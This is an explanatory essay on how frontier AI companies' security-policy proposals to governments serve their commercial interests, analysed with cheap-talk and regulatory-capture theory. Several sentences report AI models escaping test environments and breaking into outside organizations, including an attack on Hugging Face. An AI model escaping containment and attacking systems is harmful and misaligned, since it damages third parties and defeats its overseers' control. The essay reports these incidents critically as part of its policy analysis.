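# Judging AI Security Policy Proposals Written by the Companies That Would Profit

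## What AI developers have asked governments to do, and what they would gain

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025 they have given governments a lot of public advice on how to buy AI and how to protect computer systems from attackers who use it. They also sell the kinds of products their advice favors. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to government agencies and specialized models to security teams, and Anthropic also sells its model, Claude, to agencies. Both would profit from wider use of AI defenses, meaning AI products that protect computer systems by finding flaws, writing fixes or detecting intruders.

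An official who distrusts this advice can't easily get it elsewhere. Technical experts on frontier AI are few, and almost all of them work in the private sector, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The people who know best how well a new model breaks into software usually work for the company that trained it, so they gain if officials follow one particular piece of advice. They can still be right, but officials should at least know exactly what they have proposed.

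### Procurement and FedRAMP

Procurement is how a government chooses, contracts for and pays for goods and services. In the United States, the main rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which makes open competition the default. An agency publishes what it needs, suppliers bid, officials score the bids against criteria announced in advance, and losing bidders can protest. For a large system, this can easily take more than a year. Congress has also created faster routes. Under "other transaction" authority, for example, some agencies can sign prototype agreements largely outside the Regulation. The faster routes generally give officials more freedom, known as procurement discretion, to pick a supplier without a full competition. The slower rules exist to stop officials from favoring friends and overpaying, so a request for speed is usually also a request to loosen some check.

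FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, applies when the product runs in a supplier's cloud, as most frontier AI does. The supplier documents how its service meets a long list of security controls, such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data, and how quickly staff patch flaws. An accredited outside assessor tests those claims, and the government then authorizes the service. The supplier must keep reporting on its security, which officials call continuous monitoring. Other agencies can reuse the authorization. Without an authorization, a cloud company has a hard time selling to federal agencies.

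These controls cover the service and its handling of government data, but not how the AI model inside it behaves. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. Weeks earlier, one of those models had taken part in an autonomous attack on another company.

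### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited proposals for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted proposals in March.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, called federal adoption of AI unacceptably low and blamed the rules. By OpenAI's own account, FedRAMP approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for a commercial security review, with no clear evidence that it made government data safer. He wanted faster approval for AI tools that meet a short list of criteria. He also wanted agencies to be free to try AI services on real data before approval, possibly under a temporary waiver, with an ordinary commercial audit in place of the federal one. Suppliers would still continuously monitor their services while awaiting approval, and agencies would get new services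 about 12 months sooner. He also asked for quicker contracting, through routes such as other transaction authority, so that agencies could buy from frontier labs and "not just their legacy IT providers".

Some criteria for the faster path concern security, such as a recent penetration test (hired experts try to break in) with every finding addressed. Others concern nationality and ownership. Another requires the supplier to have its own model in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark. Lehane's example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. An MMLU score doesn't measure how well a supplier guards tax records, and requiring a high one favors companies that, like OpenAI, develop their own leading models. A small firm with excellent security that builds its product on another company's model would not meet this criterion.

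Lehane also asked for quicker facility clearances, which a firm needs before it can do classified work, and public money for custom national security models that have no commercial market. He proposed a single voluntary "front door" to the federal government for AI companies. Participants would share knowledge and access, and would get an easier path to government contracts, along with protection from liability, including under state laws on the security of frontier models. He justified these requests by citing productivity and competition with China, and hardly mentioned AI-enabled hacking.

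Anthropic (2025) had a larger goal but proposed vaguer ways to reach it. It asked the administration to find every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work. To do this, it wanted the White House to put substantial AI purchases in the President's Budget and remove procedural barriers, and the defense and intelligence agencies to make full use of their existing authorities. It also suggested a working group to recommend changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation that would speed up AI buying while keeping security and reliability standards rigorous.

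Other requests in Anthropic's submission could burden the company. Anthropic asked the government to build its own capacity to test powerful models and to use procurement requirements to push suppliers toward better security. It also wrote that if evidence of critical national security risks emerges, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. OpenAI wanted this kind of cooperation to stay voluntary.

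By the spring of 2026 the subject had changed to cyber defense. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that was remarkably good at finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its setup that an attacker can use). According to CSIS, leading developers at first showed such models only to trusted partners in industry and government. In April OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan introduced by Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy. The plan argues against limiting strong cyber models to very few approved partners, on the grounds that attackers will not wait and similar abilities will almost certainly spread around the world. It names no competitor, but this argument seems partly an answer to Anthropic.

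OpenAI's alternative is a wider trusted access program, in which a developer gives vetted defenders models with stronger cyber abilities, or fewer restrictions, than the public gets. A developer can't tell from a single request whether the person asking for attack code is an attacker or a defender, so models for the general public come with safeguards that hinder both. But defenders often need working attack code to prove that a flaw is real and that the fix holds.

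OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, sorts users into tiers by trust, need and defensive impact. Someone who only wants to harden their own code is near the bottom, and an organization that can protect many others is near the top. Users must accept more requirements as the models get more powerful or permissive, including identity checks, legal attestations, security commitments and monitoring. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can lower a user's tier or cut them off. OpenAI is also responsible for most of the other steps in the plan, such as extending the program to state and local officials and reaching small hospitals and water utilities through security vendors.

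OpenAI wanted officials to share threat intelligence faster and help choose which sectors to serve first. Under its plan, the government could also lead a real-time coordination hub where AI companies and cloud providers trade warnings and push out urgent fixes. OpenAI also wanted to agree with governments on a common "threat model", an account of who is attacking and with what. It did not ask in this plan for looser procurement rules.

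On August 27, 2026, more than 100 organizations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, on the company's website. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services signed it. So did security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and financial companies such as Capital One, Visa and Mastercard, as Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, reported. The signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months, and they say defenders have a limited window to get ahead. They want governments to:

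- fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack the staff or money to act
- speed up the expansion of trusted access programs
- give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable defensive AI, with authorized testing and hands-on help
- coordinate across borders, share threat intelligence and impose costs on attackers

The signatories say frontier developers should provide model access, training and "significant funding", and should make sure that AI agents are traceable. They want security companies to make AI defenses usable for the operators of critical infrastructure, and every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses with the urgency of a live incident. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, pointed out that none of the signatories attached a commitment, a deadline or a specific investment. The requests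 to governments also lack sums and dates. Some of this is already law in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence*, noted that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require vulnerability reports within 24 hours from September 11.

The requests to relax the rules come mostly from the March 2025 submissions, which assign nearly all the work to government. The requests to use AI defenses come from the 2026 texts, in which the companies take on a good share of the work themselves. The August signatories did not ask anyone to weaken procurement. Their only remark about purchasing is that organizations should raise the security bar for what they buy. But an agency that followed all of OpenAI's advice at once would raise its bar for software in general while temporarily lowering it for AI.

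### Four ways to gain

The most obvious gain is sales. If governments fund cyber defense and the money is spent on AI defenses, much of it will go to the signatories. They also recommend that organizations use cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems, and frontier developers sell both.

A week after the letter, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to help the people who protect essential services. The first recipients were to be American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The commitment is probably both a donation and a sales campaign, since it covers subsidized access to OpenAI's cyber products as well as training and technical support.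 Discounted access presumably costs the company less than its list price, so providing $1 billion of it would cost less than giving $1 billion in cash.

The following week came a multi-year agreement with the General Services Administration, the agency that negotiates purchases for much of the federal government. Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, public bodies pay no license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and half price for usage, and the same package includes support for public-sector cyber defenders. In December OpenAI made a similar offer to California's state and local agencies, described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*. With the license free and usage metered, what OpenAI earns depends on how much public employees use the product. (Cheap opening offers, like the $1-per-agency federal deal of 2025, raise a separate worry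 about what it costs to leave.)

Not every signatory is mainly a seller. Capital One is a bank and presumably buys far more cyber defense than it sells, so its signature is somewhat better evidence that the worry is real. But a bank would also like the public to pay for securing the hospitals and utilities it does business with. Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, signed a month after OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

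The signatories also gain standing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for very large stock market listings when the letter came out, The Straits Times reported. A company that governments treat as a partner in national defense looks more stable to investors and is more awkward to regulate harshly. In September OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure, and Baker announced the offer with a Ukrainian consul general on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. Ukraine clearly needs the help, since its national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, but the announcement was also very good publicity for OpenAI.

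Developers would also gain access to officials. The "front door" of 2025 and the coordination hub of 2026 would both put them in regular contact with the people who write rules and sign contracts. The shared threat model matters most here, because developers who help decide how bad the threat is would also have a say in how much to spend on it. Some of these arrangements now exist. Otto reported that an executive order of June 2026 led to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse where government and industry exchange information on AI cyber threats. Officials need what the companies know, and it's difficult to see how they would get it without meetings of this kind.

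The last gain is that attention moves away from the companies' own security incidents. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face with more than 17,000 actions, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organizations during a test, and Meta reported something similar. By August 18 members of Congress were demanding urgent action over the OpenAI incident, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The letter appeared nine days later. Its signatories mention none of these events and write about attackers in general.

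The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a company trying to distract Congress would have published such a letter in late August, and so would a company alarmed by having just watched its own models do this. OpenAI also said in August that it was slowing its model development, to its own disadvantage, while it overhauled its research and training systems.

### The critics of the August letter

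Three security professionals argued against the letter in CPO Magazine's *OpenAI: “Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense*. Donald McFarlane, an advisory board member at the firm Xcape, thought it somewhat fit the pattern in which an industry identifies an emergency and the government then buys the industry's solution. He said that if the signatories believe in a new systemic risk, they should put substantial money of their own at stake. He also wants governments to pay for basic security before adding AI to insecure infrastructure. That includes taking industrial controllers (the small computers that run pumps and valves) off the public internet, securing remote access, dividing up networks, keeping backups, and making someone responsible for the system's security.

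McFarlane and the signatories disagree less about the basics than it sounds. The signatories also blame weak authentication, misconfiguration and unpatched software, and they tell organizations to fix those. They disagree with McFarlane about what public money should buy first, and McFarlane has a strong point. Sabin described a recent attack on American water systems that used an apparently AI-generated script, and explained that AI saves attackers the time they once needed to learn how such machinery works. A controller that nobody can reach from the internet is harder to attack whether a person or a model wrote the script. AI companies earn nothing when a utility disconnects its controllers from the internet, which may be why they are unlikely to be the first to suggest it.

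John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, liked the call to share technical signs of attack, but complained that companies earning billions from the security community could offer threat intelligence for free, and some services at no cost to towns that can't pay. OpenAI's billion, a week later, partly met his and McFarlane's requests, though it is largely a subsidy for OpenAI's own products.

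Jake Williams, of the advisory firm IANS Research, was harsher. He called the conflict of interest very real and said the AI labs were trying to shift the story from "we screwed up" to the idea that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable. He doesn't believe they are, and the signatories don't literally say so either. They write that decisive action could make the digital world much more secure, and in April OpenAI described the spread of cyber-capable models, not break-ins, as almost certain. Williams's criticism of what the signatories left out is stronger. CPO Magazine observed that better guardrails and monitoring by the developers and their testing partners could have contained every incident so far. Developers can do that work without public money, but the letter comes close to mentioning it only in a few phrases on traceable agents and continuous monitoring.

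Strand's firm, for what it's worth, sells penetration tests that people carry out, so he has a stake in this as well.

A fair reply to all three is that the same companies see the threat first. A developer tests a model's hacking ability months before anyone outside can use it, then sees how people try to misuse it after release. Security vendors see the attacks themselves. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Otto that internal tests of frontier models and ongoing attacks had convinced the company of a "generational shift in cybersecurity". His company sells security products, but he may well be right. If governments discounted everything that people in his position told them, they would mostly learn about new attacks from the victims.

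### Think tanks with similar advice

Two Washington think tanks, which don't share the developers' financial interest, recommend much the same steps. In April 2026, Kertai and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*. They called for joint testing environments, shared threat intelligence, and a one-time $500 million program of matching credits to fund the use of frontier models against vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. CSIS wants Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, organizations to find and patch vulnerabilities and adopt AI defenses. It also wants Congress to pay for this work in small businesses, local utilities and open-source software.

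Neither ITIF nor CSIS is as independent as a university lab with a public grant. Large technology companies have long been among ITIF's backers, and CSIS takes money from technology and defense firms as well as from governments and foundations. A policymaker's staff should compare the current donor lists with the signatories of the August letter, which would take an hour.

Think tanks' reliance on AI developers for evidence may be a bigger problem than their funding. Kertai and Castro support their claim of urgency by quoting Anthropic's own announcement of what Mythos could do. CSIS relies on Mythos, OpenAI's cyber model and an earlier Anthropic report about attackers using AI agents. A think tank that repeats a developer's finding doesn't give officials independent evidence for it.

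CSIS also proposes that the White House ask the companies in Project Glasswing to help develop baseline security requirements for federal software. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's scheme for sharing its cyber abilities with organizations that run critical systems. Six months after the requirements are developed, the government would apply them to everything it and its contractors buy. This would give the companies a great deal of access.

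CSIS disagrees with the developers elsewhere, and its advice there is easier to trust. It recommends requiring a government review of roughly 30 days before the release of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It also recommends government funding for academics, nonprofits and a new federally funded research center to study frontier models, which would give officials a source of advice other than the developers. The center would have access to proprietary details such as training data and model weights.

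## Theory: what can be learned from an adviser who gains, and when influence becomes capture

A company that sells AI defenses is an interested adviser when it advises an official, because it gains if the official follows one particular piece of advice. Economists have modeled this situation since the early 1980s, usually with an honest official who knows less than the adviser. Theories of regulatory capture are older. Capture means that an industry has a lasting influence that steers public rules or decisions toward its own interest and away from the public's, and in these theories the official may be part of the problem.

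### How far a recommendation should move a belief

Suppose a city's security chief thinks an AI defense has a 50% chance of working on the city's systems. The seller would recommend it 95% of the time if it works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. The seller recommends it.

Suppose a product works in 100 of 200 cities in this position. The seller recommends it in 95 of the cities where it works and 90 of the cities where it doesn't. It therefore works in 95 of the 185 cities that hear the recommendation, or 51%, so the security chief learns almost nothing from hearing it.

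Suppose an independent laboratory has a test that 80% of working products pass and 20% of non-working products pass. If a product has a 50% chance of working before the test, passing raises that chance to 80%.

Under Bayes' rule, the security chief multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a ratio, which is how often the evidence would turn up if the claim were true divided by how often it would turn up if the claim were false. For the recommendation the ratio is 95/90, about 1.06. For the test it is 80/20, or 4, so a pass turns even odds into 4 to 1. It would take 26 sellers, each recommending independently, to move the odds as far as one passed test.

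A seller's advice can be weak evidence even when the seller is sincere. An engineer who believes AI defenses help nearly everyone will recommend them nearly everywhere, so a city learns no more from the engineer's advice than from a cynical salesman's. Officials can't know whether a company is sincere, but they can ask how likely it would be to give the same advice if the facts were different.

The seller's recommendation still moved the belief very slightly up, so it is no reason to believe the opposite. If the city already had good reasons to be 90% sure that the product works, it should still be about 90% sure after hearing from the seller. The objection that the seller "would say that" is a reason to go back to the other evidence.

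The city would learn more if the seller advised against its own product. That happens in 5% of the cities where the product works and 10% of the cities where it doesn't, so the chance that it works would drop from 50% to 33%. *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture notes (Jiang, 2025), describes a similar result for stock analysts, some of whom gain when investors buy. Investors who can't tell which ones do can believe bad news but not good news. By this reasoning, Anthropic's suggestion that the government require developers, including Anthropic, to test for national security risks deserves more weight than its suggestion to add AI to federal paperwork. The difference shrinks if mandatory testing would hurt Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

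### Cheap talk

The 95% and 90% above were assumptions. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an interested adviser would choose to reveal through cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without any direct penalty and the listener can't check.

In the simplest version, the true need for spending on cyber defense is a number from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. Only the adviser knows the number. The official wants to spend exactly that much, while the adviser wants to spend a bit more, say 0.05, and both know this. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual spending and the spending they wanted.

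An exact figure can't be credible here. If the official believed exact figures, an adviser who knew the need was 0.40 would report 0.45. The official would learn to subtract 0.05, so the adviser would add 0.10, and so on.

A vague message can be credible if the adviser would lose by switching to a different one. Suppose the adviser can only say which of several ranges the need falls in, and the official then spends the midpoint of that range. The adviser is most tempted to exaggerate when the need is at the top edge of a range. For the messages to be credible, an adviser at that edge must be equally happy with the midpoints of the ranges below and above it. Let *b* be the bias, *L* the length of the lower range, and *U* the length of the upper range. The adviser wants spending of *b* above the edge, so the lower midpoint is *L*/2 + *b* from the adviser's preferred spending and the upper one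 is *U*/2 − *b* from it. These distances are equal only if *U* = *L* + 4*b*, so each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

With a bias of 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the cuts fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges don't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2. In the most informative outcome, the adviser therefore has three credible messages. If the adviser says the need is low, the official can infer that it is below about 0.13, but "the need is high" could mean anything from about 0.47 to 1. Claims of great need are the vaguest because an adviser with this bias would like to make them anyway.

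Jiang gives formulas for any bias. They produce these results, where the last column compares the official's average squared error with the error of an official who gets no advice at all:

| Adviser's bias | Credible messages | What the highest message means | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | need is between 0.74 and 1 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | between 0.47 and 1 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | between 0.30 and 1 | 37% |
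| 0.20 | 2 | between 0.10 and 1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | anything | 100% |

At a bias of 0.05, advice that is free to give and can't be checked still removes about four-fifths of the official's error. At 0.20, the adviser can credibly tell the official only whether the need is close to zero. At 0.25 or above, the adviser can't credibly convey anything.

In the model, an official whose adviser has a bias of 0.05 would do better to let the adviser choose the spending. The official's loss would be 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, compared with 0.016 after the best possible conversation. Agencies often do this in ordinary contracting, letting the expert decide and accepting some padding. But the official needs to know the size of the bias. If it were really 0.30, the loss from handing over the decision would be 0.09, which is worse than the 0.083 from ignoring the adviser altogether. Disclosure rules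 help officials estimate the bias, although experiments have found that people who know about a conflict of interest often discount the advice too little.

For AI defenses, the most important assumption in Crawford and Sobel's model is that the adviser doesn't want unlimited spending. Their adviser wants more when the need is greater, but would be unhappy with far too much. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, points out that cheap talk conveys nothing if the adviser always wants the listener to say yes. A company that earns money on every license looks more like this second kind of adviser. It still has some reason to care whether its product fits, because a developer that pushed a hopeless product on a water utility would lose future sales when the product failed in public. That reason is weaker if nobody can tell afterward whether the product worked, which is often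 the case in security, since a quiet year can mean good defenses or no attackers.

A seller who always wants a sale can still be informative about which product to buy. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods and earns the same from either, and a buyer will take at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is a random number from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller says nothing, the buyer purchases half the time. If the seller truthfully says which good is better, the buyer purchases two-thirds of the time, and both sides gain. So a developer's advice about whether to protect the hospital or the courthouse first may be worth more than its advice about how much protection to buy. But Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, because the seller has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and even a slight preference for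 selling one good could change its advice. A developer may have such a preference, since frontier models and cheap models probably don't earn it the same margin.

There's also always an outcome in which the official ignores the adviser and the adviser, knowing this, says nothing useful. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative outcome instead, and later theorists found some formal support for that. Still, an agency that openly ignores everything from industry will probably get submissions that aren't useful.

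The model also favors the official by assuming that the official understands what each level of spending would do. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024), the official faces many options and knows little about how any of them would turn out, and the adviser can get exactly the outcome it would choose with full authority. An official told to "spend 0.45" by an adviser with a known bias can spend 0.40 instead, but one told to "deploy this system, set up this way" can't tell what a slightly smaller version would do, and so can only accept or reject the recommendation. Buying AI defenses for a power grid looks more like the second case. The outcome in the paper's model is efficient, in that no alternative would be better for both sides, but the adviser has nearly all the bargaining power.

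### Evidence that officials can check

An adviser who stands to gain is more informative when the listener can verify what they say. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), the latter in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who can stay silent but can't lie. They found that silence doesn't protect these sellers, because buyers assume they are hiding something bad.

Suppose ten vendors each have a different score, from 1 to 10, on a test of how well their products detect intruders. Each knows its own score and may publish it or not. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5. Vendors with scores of 6 and above then publish, because buyers are underrating them. Buyers now know that the silent vendors score 5 or less, and assume an average of 3. Vendors with a 4 or 5 publish, then the vendor with a 3, then the vendor with a 2. Only the vendor with a 1 stays silent, so buyers can infer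 its score too.

In the model from Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), a skeptical enough official can learn everything a single biased adviser knows, without a rival to check the adviser. The official has to know what the adviser wants and what kind of evidence should exist, and then assume that any missing evidence would hurt the adviser's case.

These conditions are hard to meet for AI defenses, because an official has to know what information is missing. A vendor can truthfully publish the number of flaws its model found and omit the number of false alarms, and an official who has never run a security team may not notice. Before July 2026, few officials would have thought to ask a developer whether its models could get out of a test environment, so most would have inferred nothing from a developer's silence about it.

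The vendor must also have the evidence, and everyone must know it does. A company that never measured false alarms can honestly say so, but officials can't distinguish it from one that is hiding its results. Some evidence shouldn't be published, because a full record of how a model broke into a system would help attackers. To check that evidence, officials need testers with clearance or access of their own.

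Sellers can also mislead by choosing which true results to publish. In the earlier example, 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones pass the test. If the seller runs the test five times and publishes one pass, a bad product has a 67% chance of producing that pass, assuming the runs are independent. The published pass then raises the city's belief that the product is good from 50% to only 60%. With ten runs, it would reach only 53%, barely more than after a bare recommendation, even though the seller has said nothing false. An agency that wants a pass to justify the full 80% belief has to choose the test, run it once, and see the result whether or not the product passes.

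### Rival advisers

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers an economic reason for courts to rely on opposing advocates. Suppose a government hires one investigator to look for evidence both for and against a project, and can pay only according to the final decision. Either kind of evidence might exist, and each takes effort to find. An investigator who has found evidence in favor has little reason to keep looking, because evidence against the project would cancel the first finding and leave the decision where it began. If the government instead hires one investigator for each side and rewards each when that side wins, both have a reason to search. They will be biased and may hide inconvenient findings, but the government gets more research for its money.

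Each side of a policy debate needs someone to fund its advocate, and the AI market funds only some of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete hard over whose AI defense a government should buy, and they readily point out weaknesses in each other's products. But they all gain if the government buys AI defenses from somebody, so they are on the same side about whether to buy at all.

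Milgrom and Roberts also found this limit. When officials are less sophisticated, rivalry helps only if the rivals' interests are opposed enough that, whatever the truth is, someone wants to bring it out. AI companies' interests are opposed on some questions. When OpenAI argued in April for sharing strong cyber models more widely than Anthropic had, officials got two informed views of the same risk. The older IT suppliers that Lehane complained about also have a strong incentive to defend the slow approval process that protects them, and an official could learn from hearing both sides. But hardly anyone has a similar stake in promoting McFarlane's advice to take pump controllers off the internet.

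More than 100 organizations signed the August letter. If each were an independent seller like the one in the first example, with a ratio of 1.06, a hundred signatures would take an official from even odds to more than 200 to 1. But the organizations signed the same text, and many had the same commercial reasons to sign it. If each would have signed whenever the others did, the signatures together are worth one recommendation, and the official's belief rises only to 51%. Their actual value is somewhere between these two cases, and the signatures of buyers such as Capital One add the most.

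Wolitzky describes a way to get the truth from two biased advisers who both know it. The official asks each of them separately and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both dislike, such as buying from neither. Then neither gains by lying alone. Wolitzky admits that such an action may not exist, and the method fails if the advisers agree on a story first. Officials therefore have reason to be careful with OpenAI's proposal for a common threat model, because once the companies have worked out a shared account of the danger, officials can no longer compare separate ones. Officials could ask each developer for its own written estimates before the joint work starts.

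### Costly signals

When officials can't check a claim and no rival will dispute it, a company can still support it with a costly signal. This is an act or commitment that costs the company more if the claim is false, enough to deter a company that doesn't mean it.

Suppose the seller would make a $3 million profit from the city's contract and promises to pay the city $10 million if the product fails the laboratory's test. A working product fails 20% of the time, so the promise costs the seller $2 million on average and leaves a profit of $1 million. A product that doesn't work fails 80% of the time, so the promise costs $8 million on average and turns the profit into a loss of $5 million. Only a seller whose product works would make this offer. If the penalty were $1 million, both kinds of seller would make money and offer it, so the city would learn nothing from the offer.

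The seller in this example knows whether the product works, has the money to pay, and can't dispute the test result. Software contracts often cap the seller's liability at around the price of the contract, so guarantees like this are rare.

OpenAI's $1 billion for frontline defenders is expensive, but it is weak evidence that AI defenses work well, because a company that expected to win customers would spend the money whether or not its defenses beat the alternatives. The commitment does show that OpenAI expects something valuable from the program. OpenAI's decision to slow its model development in August is a better signal that it took its own security failures seriously, since the delay doesn't bring in customers, though OpenAI may also have done it to calm Congress.

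Most corporate statements carry some penalty if they turn out to be false. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle ground between talk that has no consequences and evidence that can be checked. Advisers in the model exaggerate, and a listener who understands this can partly correct for it. But advisers with a strong case and advisers with a very strong case both make the strongest claim available, so the listener can't tell them apart. Officials can also look at where a company made its claim, because a false statement in the prospectus for a stock market listing can lead to lawsuits from investors, while the same statement in an open letter carries very little risk.

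### From influence to capture

The discussion so far has assumed that an informed official acts for the public. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that officials generally do. Before his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", he and Claire Friedland studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers, according to a 2022 anniversary collection from ProMarket, a publication of the university's Stigler Center. The 1971 article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that phrase in it.

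Stigler noted that governments can help a business by giving it money, banning substitutes for its products, or keeping out competitors. An industry with a few large companies gains a lot from such favors and can organize to get them. Millions of people bear the cost, but each loses too little to notice. Politicians supply the favors because they need votes and money. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. His examples included truck weight limits and occupational licenses.

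Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, takes a less absolute view of it, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules with real public benefits can also favor large firms. Testing requirements for new drugs are easier for big companies to meet, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close. FedRAMP raises the same concern today, as would mandatory AI testing if Congress adopted it. Lehane's top-20 benchmark criterion looks more like the barriers to competition that Stigler described.

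In 2025 the developers mostly asked for looser rules. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term corrosive capture for cases where organized companies get regulators to weaken rules, or to enforce them less, beyond what the law intended or what would serve the public. They think it has become more common than the kind of capture Stigler described. One of their examples is from the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking agencies exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. OpenAI's request for protection from liability under state AI laws is similar, although OpenAI made it openly and the government could grant it by an ordinary public vote.

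Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explain capture mainly through information. In their model, Congress relies on an agency to find out how efficiently a regulated company works. The company profits when Congress doesn't know, so it is willing to reward the agency for keeping quiet. The agency can hide evidence but can't forge it. An industry therefore has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance, because a group that wants the facts to come out has much less to offer the agency. In an earlier version of the work, Laffont and Tirole noted that, contrary to Stigler, the group that would pay the most doesn't necessarily win.

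Laffont and Tirole propose making a company's secret knowledge of its costs less valuable. With a fixed price, an efficient company keeps everything it saves, so it gains a lot if Congress thinks its costs are high. If the government instead reimburses most of the actual cost, the company gains less from hiding its costs and has less to share with a friendly official, although it also has less reason to save money. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress itself is loyal and can design good contracts, which is optimistic. But agencies could apply the idea to AI defenses by signing shorter contracts and splitting the work, so that no single decision is worth much to a supplier.

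Capture can also happen without a reward. In information capture, an industry gains influence because officials depend on it for the facts behind their decisions. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, described in the *Duke Law Journal* in 2010 how companies can gain this influence by supplying too much information. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important comment. When companies send thousands of technical pages, agency staff have to spend their time answering the industry's points, and groups with small budgets give up following the process.

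Regulators can depend on an industry for facts without anything having gone wrong. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book, summarizes political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in very complex fields, an official who wants only the public good may still make decisions that favor the industry, because nobody else has the information. The public may be better off this way than with a ban or no rules at all. In a model from *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an official who is open to capture even gets more information out of an interest group. Frontier AI is clearly a very complex field, so officials may have to accept some tilt toward developers to get their knowledge. The federal research center that CSIS proposed would reduce the tilt they have to accept.

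James Kwak, a law professor, wrote about cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. This can happen without bribes or suppressed reports, because the officials sincerely believe that serving the industry's agenda is the best way to serve the public. Kwak traced this to identity, status and relationships. He argued that officials adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they admire and people they meet often. A "front door" for AI companies and a real-time coordination hub would expose officials to all three influences. Advice from outside government can shift in the same way. Moss and Carpenter also mention work by the economist Luigi Zingales on whether industry influences academic economists, whom agencies trust as neutral experts. A think tank that takes its evidence on AI threats from developers has a milder version of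 this problem.

A company's allies can be entirely sincere and still useful to it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, called this "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking on the Sabbath. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold illegal liquor, and on Sundays the legal stores weren't competing with them. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public and enjoy the bootleggers' support in private. In the campaign for AI defenses, the hospitals and small utilities that need protection have the moral argument and the vendors have the commercial interest. (Many people at the AI companies are probably both at once.)

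Yandle's story is useful for examining the details of a proposal, though it doesn't show that closing the stores was a bad idea. Help for rural hospitals serves both groups, but a rule that the hospital must spend the money on a frontier model and not on backups serves only the vendors.

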